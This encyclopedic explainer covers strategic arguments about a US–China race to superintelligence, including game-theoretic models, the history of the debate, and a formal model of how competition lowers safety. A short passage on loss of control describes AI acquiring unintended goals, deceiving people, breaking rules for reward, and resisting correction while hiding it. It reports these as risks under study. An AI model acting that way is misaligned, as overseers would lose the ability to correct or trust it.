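# Races to superintelligence and treaties to prevent them: the strategic arguments

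## What a race to superintelligence is, and the concepts used to analyse it

A race to superintelligence is a contest between states, or between state-backed companies, to be the first to build artificial intelligence far more capable than people. Most writing on it is about the United States and China. Analyses of such a race draw on the study of arms races and on game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. The central question is what sensible governments would do if the first to succeed might dominate the rest, but rushing might ruin the winner as well as the losers.

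### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled humans. Scholars set the threshold differently. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) requires AI to match the most competent humans in every cognitive domain, while a few scholars hold that AGI has already arrived. Superintelligence (ASI) is AI that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all cognitive work. That definition is not settled either, though *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) treats a similar one as the least controversial.

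An intelligence explosion is rapid, self-reinforcing progress that begins once AI systems do the research that improves AI, and it would take AI quickly from the first level to the second. The statistician I. J. Good described it in 1965, arguing that a machine cleverer than any person could design better machines, and that human intelligence "would be left far behind". The game theorist Conitzer (2026) recounts in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* that the idea stayed theoretical for half a century, until current systems made it plausible.

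The loop could also include hardware and investment. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe cycles in which AI also improves chip design and manufacturing capacity, while each advance attracts more investment. They cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, more than half of whom gave at least even odds that technological progress would speed up more than tenfold in the five years after AI outperformed people at most tasks. Sceptics answer that even an excellent design still has to be procured, produced and put into everyday use, which may keep the economy closer to its usual pace.

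Loss of control is an outcome in which AI systems act against their developers' intentions and nobody can any longer stop or correct them. This could happen without AI being conscious or hating anyone. Developers train a system by rewarding behaviour that looks right, but many different goals can produce the same behaviour during training. The goal the system acquired may show only later, in circumstances the training never covered. Whatever its goal, a system will achieve more of it if nobody switches it off, so a capable system has a reason to resist correction and to hide that it would. The alignment problem is the task of preventing this by getting AI to pursue the goals its developers intend.

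It is uncertain how likely such an outcome is. Rendall and colleagues point to current systems that deceive people or knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward. This is evidence that the mechanism exists, but not that it would end in catastrophe. Rose Hadshar reviewed the evidence in 2023 and found it hard to be extremely confident that the risk to humanity's survival was large, or that there was no such risk.

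A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder impose its will on all rivals. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it as enough advantage for "complete world domination". The argument that AI could provide such a lead is that AGI could do most or all work, large numbers of AI systems working together could speed up science and industry, and economic superiority on that scale would turn into military superiority. It is disputed whether any lead in AI would be decisive.

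### What sets this race apart from an arms race

The prize in an AI race is faster progress in every field, including medicine, energy, manufacturing and arms, whereas states that raced for battleships or warheads wanted more and better weapons. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, think the world will probably make a century's worth of technological progress in a decade if it keeps scaling AI without an agreement to slow down. At that rate, a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at the ordinary pace.

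The contest would also have a finishing line, because a decisive strategic advantage would end it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that nobody races for gross domestic product, since no particular level of it ends the competition.

A superintelligence that its makers could not control might do damage simply because they had built it and switched it on, even for a peaceful purpose, whereas a missile does damage when someone fires it. The harm would fall on the makers as well as their rivals. Rendall and colleagues count three dangers in a race: the other side may win, the competition may set off a war, and humanity may lose control of what it has built. The first two are familiar from earlier arms races, but loss of control is new. Competition makes it more likely, because a developer that takes the time to test carefully may fall behind a rival that does not. Racing therefore means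 accepting less safety in order to build superintelligence sooner than a rival, rather than just working fast.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum identify four beliefs behind a government's case for racing: that AGI is feasible soon, that controlling it brings a decisive strategic advantage, that a nation's security depends on who holds that advantage, and that some other state is racing or soon will be. A government can study the technology itself, but it has to guess at its rival's intentions, and a wrong guess can start a race that neither side wanted.

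### The security dilemma

A security dilemma arises when steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe and provoke a response. Suppose state A builds a huge computing centre because it fears depending on state B's technology. B can see the centre but not A's motive, and has to consider that A may be seeking dominance. So B builds one too, and A takes this as proof of its original fear. Neither government wanted a contest, and both are now less secure.

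AI makes it harder to judge relative strength. Inspectors can count planes and missiles, but they have only imprecise tests for the abilities of AI systems, so two governments can look at the same systems and disagree about who is stronger. Some analysts fear that superintelligence could locate a rival's nuclear submarines or enable a missile defence that stops every missile, leaving the rival unable to retaliate. The political scientist James Fearon expects countermeasures to defeat such attempts. Rendall and colleagues reply that even if he is right, the fear alone might make states quicker to attack in a crisis. They think talk of a race could be self-fulfilling in the same way, since a China that is not racing might start if it came to believe that the United States was.

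### Three games for two states

Game theorists reduce such situations to a table. Two states, A and B, each choose whether to hold back or race without knowing the other's choice. Each cell gives A's payoff first and B's second. The numbers in the three tables are invented, with 4 for a state's best outcome and 1 for its worst.

A Nash equilibrium, the concept used to read the tables, is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. This makes it stable, but not necessarily good. Roussel and colleagues give the example of two friends who prefer different coffee shops but would each rather have company than go to their favourite. Meeting at either shop is an equilibrium, because a friend who switched to the other shop would sit alone.

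In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting, which here means racing, whatever the other side does. But both sides would prefer that neither raced than that both did.

| Prisoner's dilemma (invented numbers) | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 (equilibrium) |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. B faces the same comparison, so both race and end with 2 each when they could have had 3. Promises of restraint do not help, because each state would gain by breaking its own. A penalty for racing can help. If the numbers are treated as amounts, and any state that races loses more than 1 point through sanctions or in some other way, each state does better by holding back whatever its rival does, and mutual restraint becomes the only equilibrium.

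A trust dilemma, which game theorists usually call a stag hunt, is a game in which each side prefers restraint if the other is restrained, and defects only if it fears the other will. A state might have these preferences if it thought that racing ahead alone carried a serious risk of losing control of the AI.

| Trust dilemma (invented numbers) | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 (equilibrium) | 1, 3 |
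| **A races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 (equilibrium) |

There are now two equilibria, one where both states hold back and one where both race. In either, neither state gains by switching alone, so the outcome depends on what each expects the other to do. When the payoffs are treated as amounts and not just rankings, a state does better to hold back if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same, and otherwise does better to race. Confidence-building measures are voluntary, non-binding steps, such as a hotline, that make rivals more transparent to each other. They could lead both states to hold back without changing what either wants, while a false alarm could lead both to race.

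Chicken is named after a contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. States would be playing Chicken if racing each other left so little time for safety that catastrophe was almost certain, while a state building superintelligence alone would have time for some precautions. Each state would then be worse off if both raced than if it lived under the other's dominance.

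| Chicken (invented numbers) | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 2, 4 (equilibrium) |
| **A races** | 4, 2 (equilibrium) | 1, 1 |

In each equilibrium one state races and the other gives way. Each state wants the other to give way, so each has a reason to commit itself early and visibly to racing, but if both do, they get the worst outcome for both. A state that is sure its rival will race has a reason to hold back, whereas in the trust dilemma it would have a reason to race. A reputation for recklessness is therefore an advantage. An arrangement that made joint restraint worth more than winning, for instance by sharing the gains from AI, would remove the temptation to race while the other state holds back. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark of AI safety scenarios built on such games, pairs capability races with the prisoner's dilemma, brinkmanship with chicken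 and the adoption of safe practices with the stag hunt. Each pairing is accurate only if the payoffs it assumes are realistic.

Conitzer works out how the level of risk can turn one game into another. Let a state that starts a self-improving AI gain a benefit of 1, and let each such project do expected damage *r* to both states. Suppose first that two projects are twice as dangerous as one. If both states start, each gets 1 − 2*r*. A state that starts alone gets 1 − *r* and leaves the other with −*r*; if neither starts, both get 0. Three cases follow:

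- With *r* below 1/2, both states start, and both are better off than if neither had.
- With *r* between 1/2 and 1, the game is a prisoner's dilemma.
- With *r* above 1, starting hurts the state that does it more than it helps, so neither starts.

Now suppose that a second project adds no danger, because such systems either always end in disaster or never do. If both states start, each gets 1 − *r*, and for *r* above 1 the game is a stag hunt. Neither state would start alone, but once one has started, the other can gain the benefit by joining without adding to the risk. Conitzer compares this to two tenants who share a house that may be extremely flammable. Neither would light candles alone, but once one has lit them, the other is no safer for going without. He thinks the truth probably lies between the two versions.

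Roussel and colleagues build a larger model that includes, besides risk, the value of winning and the gap in capability between the two states. In their model, racing is hardest to avoid when the states are nearly level, and a joint pause becomes easier to sustain as the winner's advantage shrinks or the harm from losing control grows. They stress that governments act on the risk they perceive, which may differ from the actual risk. There is no agreement on which of these games the actual race resembles.

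### Where AI stands, and what people propose

Superintelligence was still hypothetical in late 2026, but Conitzer wrote in November that it had become very hard to find a concrete task that AI researchers would confidently expect to remain beyond AI for long. He added that outsiders had little direct evidence that AI could build a significantly better successor on its own. American companies lead Chinese ones. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of many tests, against 47 for the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first on another benchmark, so the order among American firms depends on the test. China's best models score about as well as American ones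 did six and a half months earlier, 80,000 Hours estimates in *China’s AI runs on American chips*. The research group Epoch AI calculated a similar average lag from earlier models, seven months since 2023. Estimates of the American advantage in compute, the processing power used to train and run AI, differ far more. 80,000 Hours estimates that America has about 16 times as much as China, while The Freedom Frequency's *America and China* puts the figure at about seven times. The China scholar Samm Sacks, quoted in *As the world debates the risks of AI* (Chan and Castillo, 2026), called the gap between American and Chinese AI "narrow and fragile".

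The size of that gap matters for policy. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has argued that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and none of them had a clear answer.

There are five positions on what to do about a race to superintelligence. The first is to stay ahead. Leopold Aschenbrenner, for example, wants the United States to win and to use part of its lead for safety, as he wrote in his 2024 essays *Situational Awareness*. The second is to stop racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, among others, argue that a race is bad even for its likely winner. The third is deterrence. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) in 2025, under which rivals would respond to any state's bid for AI dominance with sabotage.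 The fourth is a treaty under which states would either build superintelligence jointly or adopt a moratorium, an agreed halt to its development until stated conditions are met. The fifth is to prepare for any outcome, with defences and institutions that could cope whether the race slows, one state wins or the race goes wrong.

Much of the disagreement is about whether the first state to build superintelligence would hold a decisive advantage or its rivals would soon catch up. It is also about whether racing is a state's best response even when its rival holds back, or only when its rival races. Treaties raise the problems of verification, which is how parties check that the others comply, and breakout, in which a state leaves or breaches the agreement and reaches the forbidden capability before others can respond. All five positions depend on what the United States and China are trying to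 do.

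## The first arguments: how superintelligence differs from the atomic bomb

Between 2009 and 2014, a handful of researchers wrote the first arguments about states competing for superintelligence, and worked out where the race for the atomic bomb was a good precedent and where it wasn't. They mainly concluded that states have more to gain from controlling AI than from controlling nuclear weapons, but would find it harder to agree to do so.

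### From one machine to rival states

I. J. Good introduced the idea of an intelligence explosion in a paper that argued for building ultraintelligent machines soon. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) opens with the claim that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine". Good added the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. His claim was about humanity as a whole, so the argument did not depend on which country built the machine.

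The comparison with the atomic bomb began to matter when people asked whether governments should slow AI down. Carl Shulman (2009), in *Arms control and intelligence explosions*, described a stalemate over regulation. Several writers had called for regulation to gain time for safety work, because an intelligence explosion might move too fast for people to supervise. Enthusiasts for the technology answered that regulation would fail because countries compete, and the work would move to wherever the rules were loosest. Some of them cited the failure of efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Shulman asked whether the nuclear record was a good guide to AI.

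The philosopher David Chalmers heard the enthusiasts' argument from cadets and staff at West Point, the American military academy, as he recalls in a footnote quoted in Brian Tomasik's *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* (2013). Their consensus was that the United States would not try to prevent advanced AI, because doing so would only make a foreign power more likely to build it first. On this reasoning, an American superintelligence would be risky for the United States, but a Chinese one would be far riskier. A few conversations at a military academy are weak evidence of what a government would do, but they show how a state could knowingly accept a danger because it feared a rival's success more.

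### The argument of 2011

Shulman and Stuart Armstrong compared superintelligence with nuclear weapons in "Arms Races and Intelligence Explosions" (2011). Chalmers had suggested that people might choose not to set off an intelligence explosion even if they could. Shulman and Armstrong asked whether an arms race would take that choice away.

They thought drones and other automated weapons would not upset the balance between the leading militaries, because a state that was slightly behind could still deter an attack with older weapons, including nuclear ones. But faster research could create a much larger lead. A state might run an AI version of the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built the atomic bomb, and gain sole access to advanced AI for a few months or years. If it then set off an intelligence explosion, a rival only months behind could be many technological generations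 behind until its own explosion began. A lead that large was much more likely than a lead of one generation to let a state safely disarm a nuclear-armed rival.

Suppose, for illustration, that a new generation of weapons normally takes ten years to develop and AI makes research a hundred times faster. A six-month lead is then worth fifty years of ordinary progress, or five generations. If AI only doubles the speed of research, the same lead is worth one year of ordinary progress. The argument therefore depends on a very large acceleration as well as a lead. A rival that starts six months later and moves equally fast will reach each technology six months after the leader, so the leader has to use its advantage within that time or stop the rival from starting.

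The first five nuclear powers tested their first bombs several years apart, in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964, even though the Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and Britain had taken part in it. Shulman and Armstrong argued that with similar gaps and a large acceleration, the leader in AI could make its monopoly last with much less expense and loss of life than the United States would have faced in keeping its nuclear monopoly after 1949. A state that did not trust its rivals with such power, or wanted it for itself, would have a strong reason to speed up research and bring it under government control.

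They next compared the risks of accidents. Scientists on the Manhattan Project considered whether a nuclear test might ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone. Informal calculations suggested that this was extremely improbable, and a formal study after the tests confirmed it. Because the estimated risk was so small, the episode is weak evidence about whether leaders would give up a decisive weapon to avoid a large risk. Leaders might face that choice with AI, because a system that behaved well in tests while it was weak might still cause great harm once it was strong.

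Shulman and Armstrong thought it very probable that, with plenty of time and a careful, centralised effort, developers could avoid disaster by giving up dangerous methods for safer ones. But they worried that a race would not leave enough time. An accident would threaten everyone, while the benefits of being first would go mainly to the winner, so each competitor would have reason to take more risk than was good for them all.

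They gave examples of how speed might reduce safety. More computing power would let AI systems run faster or in more copies, which would accelerate research but leave people unable to supervise it in detail. To make decisions at that pace, the systems would need very general decision procedures, which are harder to predict and constrain. The states most likely to lead would be those that thought the danger was smallest or cared least about it, so the winner's confidence that its AI was safe would be poor evidence that it was.

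These differences give states stronger reasons to reach agreements on AI than on nuclear weapons. Nuclear deterrence has been fairly stable, and existing nuclear powers protect their allies, so one more nuclear state is not an overwhelming threat to the rest. But a state that develops AI capable of an intelligence explosion puts every other state at risk of an accident or domination, before it has attacked anyone.

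The obstacles to an agreement are also greater. A bomb programme needs rare radioactive materials and large specialised equipment, which inspectors can look for. AI research, as Shulman and Armstrong saw it, needed only skilled researchers and computing hardware. To verify an agreement, inspectors would have to monitor scientists and computers throughout every member's territory.

Punishment would also be less of a deterrent. If a state breaks a nuclear agreement, others can impose sanctions, but a state that had secretly completed an intelligence explosion might be strong enough to withstand them. Inspectors would therefore have to discover a breach before it succeeded, and the agreement would have to work almost perfectly in the area where verification was hardest.

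Restricting AI would also be politically difficult because ordinary advances bring large economic and humanitarian gains, which few governments would want to give up to prevent a distant and unfamiliar danger. Shulman and Armstrong thought an outright ban would need strong evidence of very high near-term risks. They saw more promise in an agreement that allowed slower, safer development and shared the benefits among all the powers.

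Shulman and Armstrong also suggested that early AI systems might help solve the enforcement problem. If those systems gave some powers a decisive advantage without causing a catastrophe, those powers could use them to enforce safety rules on everyone and "go slow" from then on. But this assumes that the first systems remain under control and that the winners use their dominance to make the world safer. Shulman and Armstrong themselves named permanent totalitarianism as a possible result of a national monopoly. Their suggestion describes how a race could end well, but it gives rivals little help in avoiding one.

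### Governments and the record of arms control

In 2011, the idea that governments would run the race at all was a guess. Tomasik gave reasons for it in an essay he wrote for the Foundational Research Institute and revised until 2016. He doubted that powerful militaries would leave advanced AI in private hands indefinitely, because it would threaten national security. He expected that the American military would at some point confiscate the work of a company such as Google, unless the military was already ahead in secret. He saw three ways this might not happen: an intelligence explosion could take everyone by surprise, the developers could stay hidden, or they could move to a country that would protect them.

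He was not very hopeful about treaties. He quotes Ted Greenwood, who concluded in 1986 that no arms control agreement had stopped a technological change that the United States wanted and was able to pursue. Greenwood found that one type of limit, on the number of separately aimed warheads that existing missiles could carry, might have held back the Soviet Union. He later judged the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles more significant, but even it stopped a particular use of known technology, not technological development. The law professor John McGinnis argued in 2010 that international institutions were not able to verify a ban on AI weapons.

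On the other side, Tomasik pointed to the bans on biological weapons, chemical weapons and blinding lasers. Neither set of cases closely matches superintelligence. The weapons in Greenwood's cases did not threaten to destroy their makers by accident, so the governments that built them had less reason for restraint. The successful bans covered weapons that most militaries could manage without, but a government that believes superintelligence would confer a decisive strategic advantage would not think it could manage without it.

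Tomasik suggested that measures such as better verification, stronger international institutions and research into the causes of arms races might help. He added that if neither Americans nor Chinese cared which government won, there would be no point in racing. He thought world government might be the best hope in the long run, but he also wanted arms control that could work among existing states.

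### When a lead becomes decisive

Shulman and Armstrong had assumed that the leader might be months or years ahead. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom asked when a lead of that length would be enough. His answer depends on the takeoff, the period in which AI rises from human level to far beyond it. He wrote its speed as a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort going into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Progress speeds up sharply at what Bostrom called the crossover, after which the AI does most of the work of improving itself. From then on, each improvement adds to the effort behind the next one. The formula can't be used to calculate an actual speed, because there are no agreed units for any of the three quantities. But it implies that an explosion requires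 effort to grow faster than the difficulty of further progress.

To estimate how far apart two projects might be, Bostrom looked at six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union both thought strategically important. His dates are approximate.

| Technology | First country | Months until the other followed |
|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States | 49 |
| Fusion bomb | United States | 36 |
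| Satellite launch | Soviet Union | 4 |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union | 1 |
| Intercontinental ballistic missile | United States | 4 |
| Missile with several separately aimed warheads | United States | 60 |

If a takeoff lasted hours or days, even a one-month lead would let the first project finish before the second began. If it lasted decades, several projects would probably go through it together. The difficult case is a takeoff of months or years, in which two projects might overlap. Katja Grace (2014) explains in *Superintelligence 7*, part of an online reading group on the book, that the leader could still end up far ahead if progress accelerated during the takeoff.

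Bostrom gave the example of a takeoff that lasts a year, with nine months to reach the crossover and three more to reach full superintelligence. If one project starts six months before the other, the follower is still three months short of the crossover when the leader reaches superintelligence. The follower would reach superintelligence six months later, but Bostrom thought the leader would have the power to stop it.

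A follower can shorten its delay by copying, spying or reading published research, and it benefits from knowing that the technology is possible. But copying may become harder as the gap grows. Bostrom compared the follower to a cyclist too far back for the riders ahead to shelter him from the wind. A leader might also stop leaks or sabotage its rivals. If an AI did the work of the leader's research staff, rivals would have no unhappy employees to bribe.

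A country with a decisive advantage may not use it. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949 and did not try to rule the world, although Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann were among those who argued for launching or threatening a first strike. Bostrom thought the United States held back partly because of the losses a war would bring, and that a large enough technological lead would remove this reason. A state that could disarm every other country without killing anyone would be much more tempted to do so. Readers of Grace's post disagreed about whether the American monopoly had been decisive. One thought a few bombs would have been enough if the United States had kept replacing them. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and could have survived losing a few cities.

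The AI researcher Paul Christiano made a more general objection in a guest contribution to the same post. He argued that new technologies usually spread, and that a small group with better tools still does research more slowly than the rest of the world unless those tools are extraordinarily good. A team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become roughly 10,000 times more productive to outcompete everyone else, which Christiano thought conceivable but unlikely. When a reader objected that a project might only have to overpower the world's armies, he answered that a 1,000-fold rise would still leave the project smaller than those armies. He agreed with Bostrom that very fast and unexpected progress could produce a decisive advantage.

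The objection is strongest against a small company or a secret laboratory. The United States or China would start with a large share of the world's economy and military power, so it would need a much smaller jump. Similarly, Grace argued that the nuclear monopoly might have let a large country dominate the world but would hardly have let a small group do so. She also noted that AI could outperform all of humanity without giving anyone a decisive advantage, if its makers sold copies to many customers with different aims.

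### The case for building it together

Bostrom proposed collaboration as the alternative to a race. *Superintelligence 28*, a later post from the reading group, lists what he hoped it would bring: more safety, slower progress, less conflict, more sharing of ideas about safety and a fairer division of the gains. He thought rivals might find it easier to compromise over the gains than they expected, because people value each additional unit of wealth less than the one before. A government sure of half an enormous fortune would therefore have little reason to risk it for the rest.

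He wanted collaboration to start early, while no state knew which of them would benefit most from it. But few governments think the project important early on. As a first step he proposed the "common good principle" that people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. Governments give up little by endorsing the principle before anyone is close to winning, so an endorsement is weak evidence of what they would do later.

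A joint project would also need a great deal of trust, because a member might copy the shared research and use it to speed up a secret project at home. Bostrom recalled that at the 1986 Reykjavík summit, Ronald Reagan offered to share his planned missile defence technology with the Soviet Union. Mikhail Gorbachev did not believe him, because the Americans would not even share their technology for milking cows. The offer failed because Gorbachev could not rely on it, whether or not Reagan meant it.

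Tomasik questioned one of the expected benefits. Competing teams keep their safety ideas to themselves, as Bostrom said, but they also keep back ideas for making AI more capable. Secrecy therefore slows AI development as well as making it less safe, and Tomasik could not tell which effect was larger. The policy researcher Miles Brundage, whose comments appear in *Superintelligence 28*, doubted that speed and safety always conflict. He thought customers might prefer careful companies, and AI that works closely with people might have to be safe to be useful. He also thought a highly secretive international project made less sense if building AI turned out to be long, gradual work.

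### What later work kept, changed and dropped

Two publications carried these arguments into the field now called AI governance. Bostrom's "Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development" (2017) asked how much developers should publish. He thought openness about safety methods and goals was probably good. He argued that sharing source code and scientific results would have short-term benefits but could also narrow the gap between competitors just before they built advanced AI. The leader might then lose its lead if it took any safety measure that caused a delay. Allan Dafoe's *AI Governance: A Research Agenda* (2018) widened the subject from a race between projects to three areas of study: the technology and how fast it might develop, the politics among companies, governments and the public, and the institutions that would govern AI well.

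Some later writers kept the premise of decisive advantage but drew different conclusions from it. Aschenbrenner opens *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, by asserting that superintelligence will give a decisive economic and military advantage, and concludes that democracies must stay ahead. *The Manhattan Trap* starts from a similar assumption and treats it as a reason not to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, however, doubt that winning the race would allow complete domination. RAND, an American research organisation, has changed the premise to "decisive economic advantage", which builds up over time as a country deploys AI widely and reinvests the proceeds.

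Many people abandoned the scenario in which a single AI leaves the world behind in one sudden leap. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) reported that he often heard this scenario called very unrealistic. He used historical analogies to argue that a project could gain a decisive strategic advantage even if progress were gradual. He presented this as one argument among many and promised a much improved version after other researchers had commented on it.

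The secret state project has not appeared in the form Tomasik expected. In late 2026 private companies were building the leading American models and selling access to them. When Shulman and Armstrong's text appeared online, a reader asked whether a corporate race deserved attention, and Brundage later argued that races could arise from competition between companies, between states, or a mixture of the two. If private companies lead development, a government has to restrain firms it does not own before it can promise another state that they will slow down.

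The early writers' assumptions about what AI research requires differ most from later conditions. Bostrom thought that it required only a personal computer, and that some of the theory needed no more than pen and paper. The most capable models now require huge numbers of specialised chips in large data centres, which are much easier to find than a few clever programmers. Modern proposals for verification focus on those chips. Small groups can still make theoretical advances undetected, so the old worry about hidden research applies most to methods that would greatly reduce the computing power AI needs.

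The point about civilian uses has held up better. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, calls it a category error to treat AI as a class of weapons that inspectors can count and cap, because AI is a general-purpose technology and states compete over its inputs. But inspectors can count some of those inputs, which partly undercuts the argument. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* accepts the comparison with nuclear weapons if superintelligence proves to be an overwhelming weapon or transforms the economy, but warns that the comparison may exaggerate how soon the effects would arrive.

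Early writers also worried that discussing an AI arms race could help start one. A friend warned Tomasik that publicising the idea might lead governments to begin racing sooner, and he considered promoting international cooperation without explaining why. He decided the danger was modest, partly because films had already made the idea of very powerful AI familiar. He also saw reasons to be open, since governments could not design verification for a technology they did not understand. He expected them to negotiate more calmly if they began decades before the technology arrived, when a short delay would matter little to them.

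By the time Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote "An AI Race for Strategic Advantage: Rhetoric and Risks" (2018), keeping quiet was no longer an option, because companies and governments were already using the language of a race. They argued that this language could encourage developers to neglect safety and make conflict more likely, even if no real race was under way. They wanted researchers to describe AI as a shared project from which everyone could benefit. They were concerned that governments would come to see AI as a contest only one of them could win, whereas Tomasik had worried that governments would learn how powerful it might become.

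## A model of the race: how competition lowers safety

Shulman and Armstrong had argued in words that competitors would take more risk than was good for them all. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) turned that argument into a mathematical model of how careful a developer would choose to be when caution slows it down. The journal version appeared in 2016, and researchers have since built several models that extend or dispute this one. Its best-known and surprising result is that developers who know more about each other's abilities, or even about their own, can be more likely to cause a disaster.

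### How the model works

In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, *x*, that is equally likely to take any value between 0 and a maximum, *µ*. Each team then chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

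Suppose one team has a capability of 0.9 and chooses a safety level of 0.6, while another has a capability of 0.7 and chooses 0.3. The first scores 0.3 and the second scores 0.4, so the weaker team wins by being less careful. The chance of disaster is then 70%, compared with 40% if the stronger team had won.

The maximum capability, *µ*, determines how much skill matters compared with skimping on safety. If *µ* is 0.1, almost any team can win by dropping its precautions, but if *µ* is 10, differences in skill are usually too large for a less skilled team to catch up this way.

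Each team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with *e* = 0 does not mind who wins, and a team with *e* = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium under three assumptions about what the teams know.

### How careful the teams are

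If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, they all face the same choice. They therefore all pick the same safety level *s*, and each of the *n* teams wins with probability 1/*n*. Suppose one team then lowers its safety by a tiny amount, *ε*.

- Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning is worth *s* to it and a rival's win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, a difference of *es*. It therefore gains *ε* × *es*/*µ*.
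- It would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it now runs an extra risk of *ε*. This costs it *ε*/*n*.

In equilibrium the gain equals the loss, so *es*/*µ* = 1/*n*, which gives *s* = *µ*/(*en*). If this value is above 1, the teams choose complete safety.

With two teams, *e* = 1 and *µ* = 1, the formula gives a safety level of 0.5. If both teams started at 0.8, either could cut its safety by 0.01, which would gain it about 0.008 and lose it 0.005. Both would keep cutting until they reached 0.5, where the gain and the loss are equal.

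In the next case, each team knows its own capability but not its rivals'. Each team makes the same comparison as before, but its chance of winning now depends on its capability. The resulting safety level is *s*(*x*) = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again up to a maximum of 1. Strong teams are more careful because they will probably win anyway, while weak teams seldom win unless they cut safety.

Finally, suppose every team knows every team's capability. Only the two most capable teams matter, and the gap between their capabilities is Δ. If the leader chooses a safety level of *s*, the second team can overtake it only by choosing a level just below *s* − Δ, which gives an expected payoff of about *s* − Δ. If the second team lets the leader win, it expects (1 − *e*)*s*. These payoffs are equal when *s* = Δ/*e*. If the leader chose a higher safety level, the second team would do better to overtake it,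 so the leader chooses Δ/*e* and wins. A leader whose lead is at least as large as *e* can choose complete safety and still win.

Averaging the winner's risk over all the capabilities the teams might have gives the probability of disaster.

| What each team knows | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 − *µ*/(*en*) if *µ* < *en*; otherwise 0 |
| Its own capability | 1 − *nµ*/((*n* + 1)(*en* − *e* + 1)) if *µ* < *en* − *e* + 1; otherwise (*en* − *e* + 1)ⁿ/((*n* + 1)*µ*ⁿ) |
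| Every team's capability | 1 − *µ*/(*e*(*n* + 1)) if *µ* < *e*; otherwise 1 − *µ*/(*e*(*n* + 1)) + (*µ* − *e*)ⁿ⁺¹/(*e*(*n* + 1)*µ*ⁿ) |

For two teams, the formulas give these figures:

| Enmity (*e*) | Maximum capability (*µ*) | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Halving the enmity or doubling the importance of skill lowers the risk regardless of what the teams know. Nobody has measured *e* or *µ* for a real AI race, so the percentages are useful for comparing situations but not for forecasting the risk.

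### Why knowing more can raise the risk

A team that doesn't know whether it is strong or weak has to choose one level of safety for both cases. Learning that it is weak gives it a reason to take more risk. Learning that it is strong should make it more careful, but this may not offset the added risk. In the first row of figures, even a team with the highest possible capability chooses a safety level of 0.5, the same as a team that knows nothing, and every weaker team chooses less. The winner's capability averages two-thirds, so its safety level averages one-third and the risk of disaster is 67%.

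When capabilities are public, the danger comes from close races. A leader with a rival just behind it has to give up nearly all its precautions to stay ahead, however capable both are. The average gap in the first row is one-third, which happens to produce the same 67%.

Whether public knowledge is safer than private knowledge depends on whether weak winners or close races are more common. With private knowledge, the winner takes large risks only if it is weak, and a weak team wins only if all its rivals are weaker still. As *µ* grows, the chance of this falls in proportion to 1/*µ*ⁿ, while the chance of a close race falls only in proportion to 1/*µ*. Public knowledge is therefore more dangerous when skill matters a great deal. But if enmity is low, a modest lead is enough for complete safety, and public knowledge can be safer. With two teams and *e* = 0.5, it is safer until *µ* reaches about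 1.7.

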